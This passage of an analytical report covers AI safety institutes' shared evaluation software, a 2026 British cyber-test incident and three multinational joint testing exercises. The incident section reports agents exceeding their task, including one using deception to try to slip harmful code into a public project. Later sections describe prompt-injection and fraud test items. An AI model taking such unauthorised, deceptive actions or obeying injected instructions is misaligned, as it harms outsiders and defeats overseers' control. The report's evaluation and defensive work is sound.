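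Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the standard for public bodies, assurance firms and developers. They expect this to lower costs for new firms and to benefit Britain by creating a pool of workers trained on the same software. They are probably right on both points, but people trained on one tool tend to write the tests that are easy to write in it, and an employer who picks another tool must retrain them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that Inspect would need sustained government support to serve as the standard, so institutes abroad would depend on British government funding.

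Lock-in to Inspect looks mild for now. The code is open, so others could continue it if Britain stopped. Questions are stored in ordinary file formats that any program can read, and Inspect can run agents that other companies built, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Elaborate sandboxes and old logs would be harder to move. It is somewhat reassuring that Apollo was able to replace a working framework with Inspect, but it has since built all its new tests on Inspect, so leaving now would presumably take longer.

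Institutes that share Inspect also don't have to share tests. An institute can use Inspect to run private questions with its own answer key. If it runs a public benchmark instead, it gets every bad question in that benchmark, even if it wrote its own software. Any worry about institutes all making the same mistakes therefore applies much more to Inspect Evals than to Inspect.

Software sharing will tend to spread the less important tests. The ready-made tests are popular public benchmarks, which may have been in models' training data. Institutes have good reason to keep the tests most relevant to catastrophic risks private. In a piece for the Network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would still withhold sensitive chemical, biological and cyber datasets.

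An institute that installs Inspect also gets its default settings, whatever questions it puts to the models. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should use the same graders for every model they compare. Inspect's default judge setting does not keep the grader the same across models, so an institute that leaves it unchanged will break this rule, perhaps without knowing it.

### The incident in Britain's cyber tests

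In August 2026 AISI published its report on the cyber test in which agents had acted against real people and organisations. The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. AISI ran seven models, for 122 runs in total, to compare a new range with an existing one. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and they stopped the test within about an hour.

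AISI found that agents had gone beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, though it admitted that several had come close.

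Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about 21%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. Evaluators normally isolate runs from each other, but in this test one agent left public messages and materials online, and later agents found and used them. Open internet access therefore made the measurement less reliable, as well as endangering outsiders.

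AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they didn't escape from anything. It called this and the disabled filters "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs live. Some task instructions were faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going outside the task. That explains part of the behaviour, but some agents went outside the task even with correct instructions.

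The access was deliberate, so Inspect's default settings were not to blame. When AISI introduced its sandboxing toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, and it was studying how to defend against models that attack their sandboxes. Even if the toolkit prevented both problems, it would not stop an agent from using a connection it has permission to use.

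AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after making three changes. It tightened controls on internet access, which evaluators must now justify each time. It introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. It also reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

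The first change applied detailed network controls to cyber ranges, where the agents were best equipped to do damage. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the hardest range AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). AISI will presumably have to build harder ranges and test more capable agents on them, so the new controls will need the regular review that the old ones did not get.

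### Whether others shared the fault or took up the remedy

AISI described its incident as "one of several across the sector", but said the circumstances differed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed trouble in hacking tests shortly before. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes those cases as models breaking free of their constraints. If that is accurate, the barriers in the companies' tests failed, whereas AISI's test had no barrier between the agents and the internet.

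More broadly, all three gave capable agents a hacking task in an environment that could not confine them to it. AISI's remark about common practice also suggests that other evaluators were leaving internet access open and had either been luckier or not checked for problems. But AISI was explaining its own accident, so it had some reason to present its choices as normal. It has begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and it would be sensible for other institutes to do the same.

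Open internet access was not universal, even among users of Inspect. On METR's platform, a sandbox has no internet access unless someone grants it. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* requires this for cyber evaluations unless the test explicitly calls for access. The rule may be older than the British incident, so it is not evidence that METR copied the remedy. AISI wanted METR to review the incident independently.

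No other national institute seems to have announced that it was adopting the three British changes. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November by the Australian Signals Directorate, is the nearest equivalent. The directorate is Australia's cyber intelligence agency and is separate from the country's AI safety institute. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, monitor tests, limit permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The advice expressly covers tests with those safeguards reduced or switched off, as in the British case.

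Australia could have copied Britain, since it had signed an agreement with the British institute in May and its guidance appeared six weeks after the British changes. But the similarity is weak evidence of copying, because almost any security agency would recommend containment, monitoring and a working off-switch.

The Network has not yet provided a way to apply the remedy either. Its July 2026 guidance does not cover agentic tests, though the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that members plan to give them particular attention next. On 12 October, AISI also said it would develop shared technical practices with developers and other governments.

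A change to the software might spread faster than any of this. Inspect's own sandbox already has no network access, but evaluators lose that protection when they write a custom configuration, as they must for most cyber ranges. Some add-ons have their own defaults. According to Meridian Labs, the add-on that connects Inspect to Daytona, a cloud service, blocks all network access only if the user turns that setting on. On its strict setting, METR's platform will not run a task configured for internet access unless the evaluator has listed the addresses it may reach. If Inspect worked this way for custom configurations, every institute that installed the update would have the first of the three British changes by default.

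## The three joint tests of 2024 and 2025

Two institutes that run the same test on the same model can get different scores. Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network held three joint exercises to find out how much their scores would differ and why. They were studying the tests more than the models, so the most useful results concern what makes a score unreliable.

### The pilot of November 2024

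The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in the weeks before the Network's San Francisco meeting. They chose three public benchmarks and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so nobody needed an access agreement. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The exercise was a trial of procedure, so it hardly mattered that none of the three benchmarks measures danger or that, as the institutes conceded, the first two were probably too easy for current models.

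The teams met weekly, wrote down their settings, and used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and the Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Yet the American score was 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the institutes traced the difference by exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together. Their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the program looks for the answer in the wrong place or cuts the model off before it gives the answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

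Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its respectable score of 89.9% if it had tested alone. The comparison exposed the problem because the teams had set up the test separately; if all three had run Singapore's code, they would all have got 89.9%.

The differences on SQuAD2.0 had another cause. The score there was F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

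*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The model scored 73.3 when the British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, 77.5 when Singapore's institute added four examples, and 82.7 when the American institute had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The gap of more than nine points came from different elicitation, not from a mistake by any institute. A reader who saw only the highest and lowest scores might well have thought they came from two different models. The institutes suggested registering a test's design in advance and reporting a range of scores across different prompts.

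Only the Americans ran MMMLU, so there were no other results to compare with theirs. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the others. The institutes thought that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and the next exercise relied heavily on them.

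### Ten languages and a cyber test in February 2025

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which checked whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

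The full set had 699 prompts. Four hundred came from AILuminate, an industry benchmark, and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48 came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset, and covered private or sensitive information. The remaining 251 were prompt injections, which are meant to make a model ignore its original instructions, for example by telling it to forget them and reveal a password. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translated prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

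Singapore ran the tests in Moonshot, and a third model judged the answers. Native speakers then graded the same answers, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the judge. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and none was more than about 15% behind. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

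Some gaps were larger than these averages show, and a developer who tested only in English would have missed most of them. The Japanese team found that prompt injections worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, but only 26.3% of the time in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which an injection worked in only one language, and 98 of those were in Korean. In French, both models resisted over 90% of the attacks that disguise a forbidden word by breaking it up, but only about 20% of those that dictate the format of the answer.

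The acceptability figures have a more basic weakness, which is that an acceptable answer could mean either that the safeguard had worked or that the model had not understood. When prompted in Cantonese, one model answered in English half the time and mostly in Mandarin otherwise. Some Telugu answers were gibberish or unrelated to the question, and the annotator often had to mark them as harmless. Each language also had only one scored run, and several had a single annotator.

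Britain led a smaller cyber strand, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on an internal French benchmark. The Network reached its advertised figure of over 130,000 cyber prompts by running 13,000 French prompts ten times each. It also ran the 40 agentic Cybench tasks ten times in each of two languages, for another 800 attempts. Members wanted to know whether the model was worse at hacking in Japanese or Korean than in English, but they published no scores from either benchmark.

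The institutes reported a gain in efficiency. This time they agreed on Inspect and all the cyber prompts in advance, which saved the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot. That was sensible for a small group with a summit deadline, but it meant giving up the separate set-ups that had exposed Singapore's low score three months earlier.

### Agents in nine languages in July 2025

The third exercise tested models' actions rather than their answers. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). All ten members except the United States took part, though the cyber strand used an American version of Cybench. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including the national science agency's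 Data61, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two anonymous models 156 tasks in each language and simulated tools, such as email and banking functions. Model A was a large closed model, and Model B was a smaller open-weight one. The institutes added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

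The tasks came in three kinds. In 93 of them, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In 38, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In the last 25, the user made an innocent request that carried a hidden danger. For instance, the agent might have to post prepared tweets, one of which contained a password. In the last two kinds, refusing the user's request counted as a failure.

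The pass rate is the share of tasks that human annotators marked as passed:

*pass rate = tasks passed ÷ all tasks*

In Kiswahili, Model A's rate of 50.6% corresponds to 79 of the 156 tasks. The standard error of that figure is

*√(0.506 × 0.494 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.04*

or four percentage points, so a gap of five or six points between two languages may mean nothing.

The discrepancy rate measures how often a judge model disagreed with the annotators about whether an agent had passed. It leaves out tasks that the annotators could not assess:

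*discrepancy rate = disagreements ÷ tasks that humans could assess*

The institutes used two judges, a large closed model (C) and a smaller open-weight model (D). If annotators cannot assess 6 of the 156 tasks, and a judge disagrees with them on 36 of the other 150, that judge's discrepancy rate is 24%.

| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
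| English | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% | not given | not given |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Mandarin | about 39% | about 27% | 43% | 55% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% |

Most of these figures come from the teams that annotated each language. The pass rates for Japanese and Mandarin are weighted averages across the kinds of task, and several of the judges' figures are averages across fraud and leaks. Singapore's overall analysis gives narrower ranges of 15–36% for judge C and 23–41% for judge D. The teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could assess. The Australian team, which annotated the Mandarin results, attributed its high figures partly to such tasks, although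 the official formula excludes them.

Model A did better than Model B in every language. Comparing languages is much harder because each had different annotators. On 13 fraud tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material, the Kenyan team passed Model A every time in Kiswahili, while the model passed four in English and one in Mandarin. This wide spread probably has more to do with how each team read the rules than with the languages. Even in English, the Canadian, French and Korean teams reported slightly different scores for Model A, between 57% and 60%.

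Both models scored lower than those in the February exercise. The highest score for any combination of model and risk was about 99% in February and 60–70% in July. Seah and colleagues take this as a possible sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots. They may be right, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, and the July pass rate also counts a task as failed if the agent was unable to carry it out. In the English tests, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for this reason.

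A model can also look safer than it is because it fails at the task. Model B scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team, which annotated the Farsi results, saw many failed attempts to use tools and concluded that the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi rather than better at recognising them. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. In Telugu, Model A started a harmful act without finishing it in 36% of fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English, and a more capable agent might well have finished.

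The French team called a single pass rate "extremely difficult to interpret" and wanted a separate rate for each kind of task. The Korean team wanted a separate refusal rate. Both suggestions seem right, because a user asking for a fake passport is a different problem from an agent leaking a password.

### How far the judge models could be trusted

An institute with few speakers of a language will be tempted to use a judge model for grading. In February, the judge disagreed with the human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of the time) and Telugu (15%), followed by Mandarin, Farsi, French and Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages. In July, the two judges disagreed with humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

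Some of that increase may come from better procedure. In February the annotators could see the judge's verdict while they made their own, which probably drew some of them towards agreement. In July, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet.

A low discrepancy rate can also hide serious errors. In February the Japanese team checked the judge's verdicts on 400 of one model's answers. The judge and the humans disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 19 cases, or under 5%. But the humans had found only 30 unacceptable answers, and the judge had missed 19 of them. On the other model's answers it missed 40 of 81. The judge never rejected an answer that humans had accepted, so its rejections were worth taking seriously, but its acceptance of an answer was not much evidence that the answer was safe.

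The judges' mistakes could change which model came out ahead. In July the Japanese team compared one judge's grades with human grades on the 25 innocent English tasks with a hidden danger. Humans passed Model A on 68% of them and Model B on 28%. The judge also passed Model A on 68%, but it passed Model B on 72%. An institute relying on this judge would have concluded that the models were about equally good, or that Model B was slightly better.

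In many of the errors, a model warned that something was illegal and then explained how to do it, and the judge accepted the warning as enough. In Farsi, the judge often missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. It also faulted a Farsi ballad for endorsing illegal weapons. The ballad was about a hero with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, and the judge accepted the English version, in which the hero was called Caleb. In July both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators.

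Human graders were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other in February, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Shared rules did not always make grading consistent. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure because the guidelines allowed it if the model added a warning. The annotator thought this rule was questionable. But Vij and colleagues list warnings followed by harmful help among the models' main failures, so annotators elsewhere must have applied the rule differently.

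Judges are probably acceptable for a first review if people check a good share of what they pass. The Canadian team also tried a small model designed to detect harmful prompts before they reach an agent. It flagged at least 96% of the prompts the team tried in both Farsi and Telugu. The team did not report how many harmless requests it would have blocked, which matters because customers would soon switch off a filter that kept blocking them.

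### Settings, prompts and broken test environments

In the July cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more anonymous open-weight models, E and F. They used Cybench again, along with InterCode, a set of 79 mostly easier hacking tasks. They ran every task ten times with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

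The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks but only 10% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. Telling the models to reason in steps, or giving them an example, did not help and lowered some scores by a few points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks, neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the agents' tools had a significant effect. An agent without its Python tool ran Python from the command line instead.

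When the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on InterCode and its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out the least likely words. The list of key findings in Seah and colleagues' report swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. The mistake matters little here because the models are anonymous, but the same mistake about two named products could mislead a buyer.

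The testers also checked whether the agents had failed only because they ran out of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, because Model E was mostly repeating itself. Model F was more likely to give up. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hide a more capable model's ability, which seems even more important now that frontier models can make use of much longer runs.

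Repeating the tasks showed that success often depended on chance. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. The scores became steadier over the first five attempts, but only slightly steadier over the next five. In the fraud and leakage strand, testers ran each task only once per model and language. If the agents' results there varied nearly as much, some of the apparent differences between languages were due to chance.

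Reading the transcripts exposed faults in the tests. One InterCode prompt gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", an error that directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file that was freely available online but that the test computer could not download, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the faults do not account for every failure.

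An automated scan of the InterCode transcripts found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the models usually failed, and in very few of those they usually solved. Some of the "hard" tasks may have been hard mainly because something in the environment was broken. An institute that looks only at final scores would miss this. Sharing the transcripts among several teams made it practical to read enough of them to find these problems.

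### What translated tasks can reveal

The joint exercises were much better at checking tests than at producing new ones. Seah and colleagues list the origins of 158 fraud and leakage tasks, two more than the 156 they say each language had. Of these, 148 came from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote the other ten, all about fraud. The institutes had good reason to reuse tasks, since few public tests for agents existed and a custom set in nine languages would have taken much longer. They adapted many tasks and wrote some of the tools from scratch, but most of the ideas about what fraud looks like came from those benchmarks.

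Translation works well for one purpose, which is checking whether a safeguard depends on the language of the request. In one of the Kenyan tasks, the agent was instructed to pose as customer service for the telecoms company Safaricom and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN of M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu.

A translated prompt has to ask for the same thing as the original, but some did not. In February, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotator judged answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016.

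Some questions showed obvious signs of where they came from. One question in the Telugu set was whether a pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, an ethnic minority in Japan. In a July task, the agent had to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. The institutes copied questions openly because identical questions make languages easier to compare, but either request is unlikely to pose much risk to a Telugu speaker in Hyderabad.

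Better translation would fix only some of this. In the Hindi tasks, the Singaporean team replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, and some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, the Indian payment system. That made the stories more believable, but the frauds in them had still been thought up elsewhere. A fraud that depends on how people use UPI would appear in the test only if someone who knew about it wrote it down. The Farsi prompts were formal, though people often chat in a very different, informal style. Software rarely contains Telugu, so an agent that fails with half-translated tools may be failing at something few real users would ask of it.

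Ten Kenyan tasks are too few to measure how well a model resists fraud in Kenya, let alone in India or Iran, but they suggest that local knowledge can improve a test with little extra work. The Canadian team recommended trying small samples in each language before writing the full set, which would also have caught some of the translation errors.

The Network has had time to try this, but does not seem to have published a fourth exercise. AISI's account of the members' meeting in July 2026 describes written guidance, demonstrations of tools and essays on open questions, but no new joint test. Bias also remains untested in these exercises. Slides by Korea AISI list harmful and biased content across cultures as a possible subject for the third exercise, but the members chose fraud, leaks and hacking, for which they could find more ready-made tasks for agents.

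## Kenya's role in the joint tests

Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, the only tasks in it that a member had written from scratch. In the February exercise, the Kenyan team had graded two models' answers to Kiswahili prompts and written up the results. In July it did the same for agents, translated the tasks into Kiswahili, wrote simulated tools for its own tasks, and helped analyse the records of the hacking tests. Kenya, the Network's only African member, did more of the work in July than in February, but neither report mentions it running a model.

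Taking part in a shared test might teach an institute to test models on its own, or only to supply parts for someone else's test. Kenya had been promised something closer to the first. According to Kenya News Agency, the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the Network's first meeting that the members aimed to create a global platform for technical expertise that would benefit every country.

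### Taking part and being in control

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for telling the two outcomes apart, covering power, access, adequacy and independence.

One part of an institute's power is design authority, which is control over what a test covers and how evaluators score it. An institute can hold some of this authority by contributing tasks or languages while another sets the rules. In July, Kenya wrote the task about the fake M-Pesa link, but under Singapore's annotation guide, an agent that began the fraud and then stopped had failed.

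Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has it only if nobody can withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. They therefore count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own, but treat free credits from a cloud company as partial control.

Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator can use the resources, such as how long it has them and whether it runs the models or works from someone else's output. Adequacy covers both rigour and fit, since a rigorous test about American social security numbers could still be of little use in Nairobi. Independence means the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results, repeat the test and keep going without a supplier's approval.

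The two kinds of authority can combine in four ways, and Adan and colleagues found three of them among twelve African evaluation projects. South African universities had both kinds when they built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. They had no dedicated funding and used their own computers and paid cloud services. Adan and colleagues call this "constrained independence" because a shortage of money or staff still limits the work.

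Masakhane, a network of African researchers, controlled only the design of its tests, an arrangement called "dependent innovation". For its Uhura benchmark, it translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on commercial models, partly with free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested.

In "extractive collaboration", the African side has neither kind of authority, or only a partial say in the design. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of hardware can't explain why the analysis happened in Spain.

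The fourth combination, "execution without design", appeared only in the Network's joint tests.

Design authority alone never brought more than partial independence in the twelve projects. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding of the joint tests is better evidence about Kenya.

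### The 29 records

Adan and colleagues made one record for each member in each exercise, which gave ten for the pilot, ten for February and nine for July, when the United States did not take part. The table sorts the records by whether the institute designed anything and whether it ran models. Leading an exercise counts as design, as does adding new tasks, tools, measures or variations of a test. Translation, grading and analysis do not count.

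| Documented role | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed and ran models | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Designed only | 0 | 1 (France) | 1 (Kenya) | 2 |
| Ran models only | 0 | 0 | 1 (EU AI Office) | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Role not documented | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Eight of the records belong to institutes that led all or part of an exercise, and in all eight the institute ran models. Japan is a slightly weaker case. It led the February language tests jointly with Singapore but ran only its own tests in Japanese, while Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages.

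Among the institutes that did not lead, only Australia ran models in both later exercises, and only France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office joined it in July. Kenya was one of four non-leading institutes that helped design the July tests, and the only one of the four that ran no models. Canada ran none in either exercise, so a country's wealth does not explain which institutes ran models.

Kenya's July record appears under "designed only", but Adan and colleagues classify it as extractive collaboration because Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the rules. The distinction is fair, but the label seems too harsh. Japan contributed less to the July design than Kenya did, and it would be odd to say that Singapore extracted something from Japan.

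The EU's AI Office is the only institute to have run tests that others designed. It did this in the July hacking exercise, which Britain led. This is a modest role for a body that now has the legal power to demand access to models.

The classification is also debatable. Seah and colleagues report that each institute running the hacking tests varied different settings. South Korea got credit for design partly because it varied the temperature and the model size in the fraud and leakage tests. If the AI Office chose its own variations, it arguably deserved the same credit, which would leave the "ran models only" row empty.

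### Could Kenya have run the tests?

All of this coding is based on published documents. Adan and colleagues checked their reading informally with participants in several projects but did not use those conversations as data. They warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work, and that "not documented" means only that nobody reported a role. The seven records from the pilot are blank because the pilot report named only its three leaders.

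A more serious problem is that an institute's role in one exercise is a poor guide to what it can do. In nine records, an institute contributed without running models. Five of those records belong to institutes that ran models in another exercise. The United States ran the pilot, then three months later only commented on the February hacking analysis. Japan ran tests in February but only translated and graded in July. Neither had lost the ability in between. The other four records belong to Canada and Kenya, two each. Neither ran models in any of the exercises, so we can't tell from the records whether they were able to.

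France's progress is encouraging for Kenya. In February, France contributed a hacking benchmark but ran no tests, which was roughly Kenya's role in July. By then, France was running its own variations. Kenya has not had the same chance to progress because there has been no fourth exercise.

The leaders also had practical reasons to run the models themselves. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept" ahead of the Network's first meeting. It makes sense for a trial with a fixed date to rely on whoever has a working platform. Running every language on one platform also avoids the differences in settings that had complicated the pilot. If nine institutes had each run one language, nobody could have told whether a gap between the Kiswahili and Korean results came from the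 model or the set-up.

These reasons could explain why nobody asked Kenya to run models, but they don't show that it could have. For the February tests, it probably could. According to Vij and colleagues, the test data and metrics are publicly available in the open-source Moonshot, and both models were open-weight. Adan and colleagues object that the records give Kenya no right to repeat the evaluation, but nobody needs special permission to use public software on a public model. Kenya already has people to grade the answers, so it would need only a rented machine and a few hundred Kiswahili prompts.

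The July tests would be harder to repeat. One of the two models in the fraud and leakage tests was closed, so Kenya would depend on its developer. The hacking tests also needed far more computing. With 119 tasks, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the most that one model could use in a single round was

*119 × 10 × 2.5 million ≈ 3 billion tokens*

At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $3,000, though frontier models usually cost more per token. Many small institutes could pay this once, but paying it again for each new model and each change of settings would take a regular budget.

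Adan and colleagues also argue that the judge models worked worst in the languages of members with the least control. In July the judges did disagree with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most categories. But Singapore's own team handled Hindi, and in February the judge had done worst in Japanese, the language of a joint leader, and much better in Kiswahili. There may therefore be no consistent pattern, and Adan and colleagues themselves say the records can't show that the division of authority caused the errors.

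### What Kenya gained

The same four Kenyans co-authored both reports, so they had graded hundreds of answers before they wrote tasks. Their move from grading to design looks like real learning, but much of Kenya's experience of these tests may be limited to these four people.

The Kenyan testers also improved the exercises. In February they found that the judge model had missed a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi", Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't". In July they noticed that the safer of the two agents would share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking. A grader in London could have spotted the problem with the records, but probably not the missed refusal. The testers wanted models to follow regional expectations about privacy, and recommended hiring more graders fluent in Kiswahili and adjusting judge models to the language.

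The status of the institution these four people work for is less clear. Adan and colleagues write that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, and lacks only dedicated computing. Yet Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, reports that the Kenyan government published a draft AI policy in July 2026 under which such an institute "will also be created". The policy might just give an existing team a stronger official basis. If so, Kenya's case is close to the reverse of decoupling, since its staff were doing part of an institute's work before the government had finished setting one up.

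Under the draft, the institute would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely used. The Network's joint tests have never covered bias, so repeating them would not be enough. Kenya would have to choose or write its own tests and decide what counts as a failure, work that Singapore controlled in the July exercise.

The draft policy addresses the lack of computing with a national programme that would give researchers, public bodies and start-ups access to computers, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. It also includes an institute that would do model testing, red-teaming and incident tracking. None of this had been built when the government invited comments, and the money may have to come from abroad. The International Science Council (2026) found that most funding for AI research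 in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

In September 2026 Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, according to Whitehead (2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). If the declaration ever led to free use of Anthropic's models for testing, Adan and colleagues would count this as partial control at most, because the company could end that access.

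Kenya could borrow equipment from its own universities. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) records that Australia relied on outside research groups in both February and July. In The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, Professor Ayiro, a Kenyan academic, argues that the country's private universities already have the infrastructure and expertise for AI research. An institute with four experienced evaluators and a university's computers could run much of what the Network has published.

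### Sharing control more widely

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for future joint tests. Each participant should lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. Each should get direct access to computing power and to the models. The organisers should put the terms of access in writing, for several years at a time. The tasks should reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and the judge models should be checked in every language. Finally, participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

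According to the paper, Kenya's part in the July exercise partly met the conditions on design, local fit and independence, but not the one on direct access. The public record does not show the terms of access.

The condition on leadership would be the hardest to apply. The July exercise covered three kinds of risk, so giving each of the nine participants one to lead would have required many more tasks and much more coordination. Members could take turns leading, though a country with four evaluators might reasonably prefer not to. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and they plan to interview participants about how the members divided the work.

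Written terms and the freedom to publish and reuse would take very little effort, and the Network could agree on them before its next exercise. Direct access would take more, but it would also benefit the other members. If Kenya ran the Kiswahili tasks itself while Singapore ran them on its own platform, the two could catch each other's mistakes, as the three institutes did in the pilot.

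## The common written guidance of 2026

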